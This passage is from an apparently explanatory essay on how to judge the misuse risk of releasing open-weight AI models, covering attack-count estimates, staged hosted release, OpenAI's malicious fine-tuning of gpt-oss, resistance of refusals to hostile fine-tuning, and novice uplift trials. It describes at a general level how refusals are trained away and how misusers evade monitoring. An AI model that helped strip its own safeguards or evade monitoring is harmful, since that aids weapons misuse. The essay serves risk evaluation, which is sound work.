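The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. In practice, clumsy attacks are much more likely than careful ones to appear on each list. If there were 200 break-ins, and each list caught 60% of the 100 clumsy ones and 5% of the 100 careful ones, each list would contain 65 cases, and about 36 would be on both. The formula would give a total of about 117, implying that 23 cases are missing from the lists, when the true number is 106. The estimate would omit nearly all the careful attackers, whom critics worry about most.

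The method also needs some cases, because the formula divides zero by zero if both lists are empty. The method could still estimate the detection probability for a more common event, such as a failed break-in. The two sides could then use that figure as a starting point in their advance statement.

### Staged release as an experiment

A developer can gather evidence before it publishes any weights. Thinking Machines, the company behind the Inkling models, proposes to widen access in stages. A limited group would first use a model through the company's servers, and then the public would do so under monitoring. The company would publish the weights only if the evidence supported it.

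Unlike an open release, a hosted stage lets the developer count attempts at misuse as well as successful attacks, because the developer knows how many people used the model and can examine their requests. The most useful stage may be hosted fine-tuning, where customers train the model further but the weights stay on the company's servers. Thinking Machines sells a service of this kind, called Tinker. The company could count the customers who try to train the refusals away and measure what the altered models can do, and it could still cut those customers off.

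Monitored access is a poor guide to unmonitored use because people with something to hide avoid monitoring, as some offenders who make child abuse images already do. Suppose 20 users of a hosted model seriously seek help with a weapon during the trial. If nine in ten people with that aim avoid monitored services, the real number is 200, and the other 180 would not appear in the company's logs.

Suppose the developer has a 30% chance of detecting a serious attempt during the trial if the model would be dangerous once its weights are public, and a 5% chance if it would not. For someone who starts with a 50% probability of danger, a detected attempt raises it to 86%, while a trial with no detected attempt lowers it only to 42%. So a trial can give strong grounds for withholding the weights, but only weak grounds for publishing them.

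Thinking Machines wants the stages to move fast enough for defenders' lessons to stay relevant, but a short trial cannot reveal harms that take a year to prepare. The company has not yet said what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or halting the process, but it plans to publish criteria later. Without those criteria, a developer could treat almost any trial as permission to continue.

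### Attacking one's own model

A developer can also test what misusers could do with a model before releasing it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. Its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning because it aims to make the model as capable as possible in a dangerous field.

The researchers trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating a biological threat, and let it browse the web. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for success. For hacking, they trained it to write and run code in capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They compared the resulting models with open-weight and closed ones.

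The modified gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for high capability in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to publish the model.

This is better evidence about gpt-oss than a first year without observed misuse, because it does not depend on whether a capable misuser tried the model and got caught. But "worse than o3" is reassuring only if o3 itself would have been safe to release with open weights. By then o3 had matched a top team of virologists, and experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that an AI reaching that level would make a human-caused epidemic five times as likely. A model can therefore be below OpenAI's threshold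 and still be close to a level that worries experts.

OpenAI was right to fine-tune the model instead of just asking it dangerous questions. *Guardrails Under Test*, from CTC at West Point, separates what a model can do from what it will do when asked, and describes a benchmark that compares how open and closed models respond to terrorists' requests. For an open-weight model, what it can do matters much more.

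Some researchers doubt that tests can ever establish that a model is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic said that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

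A failed attempt to make a model dangerous is evidence that it is safe, though Krueger is right that no test can prove safety. How strong the evidence is depends on the chance that the testers would have succeeded if the danger were real. Developers could measure that chance by training a dangerous skill into a model, hiding it behind refusals, and giving the model to testers who don't know whether the skill is there. If testers recover such skills 80% of the time, their failure with a real model cuts the odds that it is dangerous by 80%, compared with only 20% if they recover them 20% of the time.

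Critics would have less reason to worry if a developer removed a dangerous ability and skilled teams could not restore it, though attackers would have years to improve on those teams' methods. Casper reported in November 2025 that carefully selecting training data makes a model about ten times as resistant to tampering. But the best techniques withstood only a few dozen to a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights. Withstanding tens of thousands of steps would be much stronger evidence that attackers could not restore the ability.

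### Trials with novices

A controlled trial of uplift tests a model together with the people using it, unlike tests of the model alone. Researchers give the model to a random half of a group of novices and compare the two halves.

The results of Active Site's trial are consistent with success by four of 77 novices with language models and five of 76 (6.6%) without. Those counts give a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the success rate with models divided by the rate without. The models could therefore have cut novices' success rate by four-fifths, almost tripled it, or had an effect anywhere in between. Amodei's estimate that models might be "doubling or tripling" the likelihood of success falls mostly within that range.

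If the models had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of a statistically significant result. A non-significant result was therefore likely whether or not they doubled it, just as an empty record is likely over a short period. The actual counts are more informative. They are about 2.6 times as probable if the models made no difference as if they doubled the success rate, comparing the best-fitting version of each hypothesis. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give a doubling a probability of about 28%.

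A trial would need about 320 novices in each group, four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate from 6.6%. Researchers could save money by measuring an easier step. If 30% of novices can complete it unaided, about 40 people in each group would be enough to detect a doubling. But success at an easy step may matter little if novices then fail at a hard one.

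To inform a decision about open weights, a trial should have three groups. One would have only the internet, the second would also have the best open-weight models already available, and the third would have the new model with its refusals removed. The difference between the second and third groups is the uplift from the release. The researchers should also publish forecasts beforehand, as Parry and colleagues did for Active Site's trial, so that nobody can falsely claim afterwards to have expected the result.

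Even a large trial of this kind would cover only some attackers, because volunteers with eight weeks in a laboratory are a poor substitute for the well-resourced groups that most concern Tse and colleagues. A new model can also make a trial out of date within months.

A trial also cannot show how many people want to carry out an attack, so researchers have to combine its result with a count of attempts. Suppose records from closed models suggested that ten groups a year would seriously try to make a certain weapon, and a trial found that a new open-weight model raised their chance of success from 5% to 10%. The expected number of successes would rise from 0.5 to one a year. Even if observers detected every success immediately, they would need six years without one to shift the odds against the higher rate by a factor of 20.
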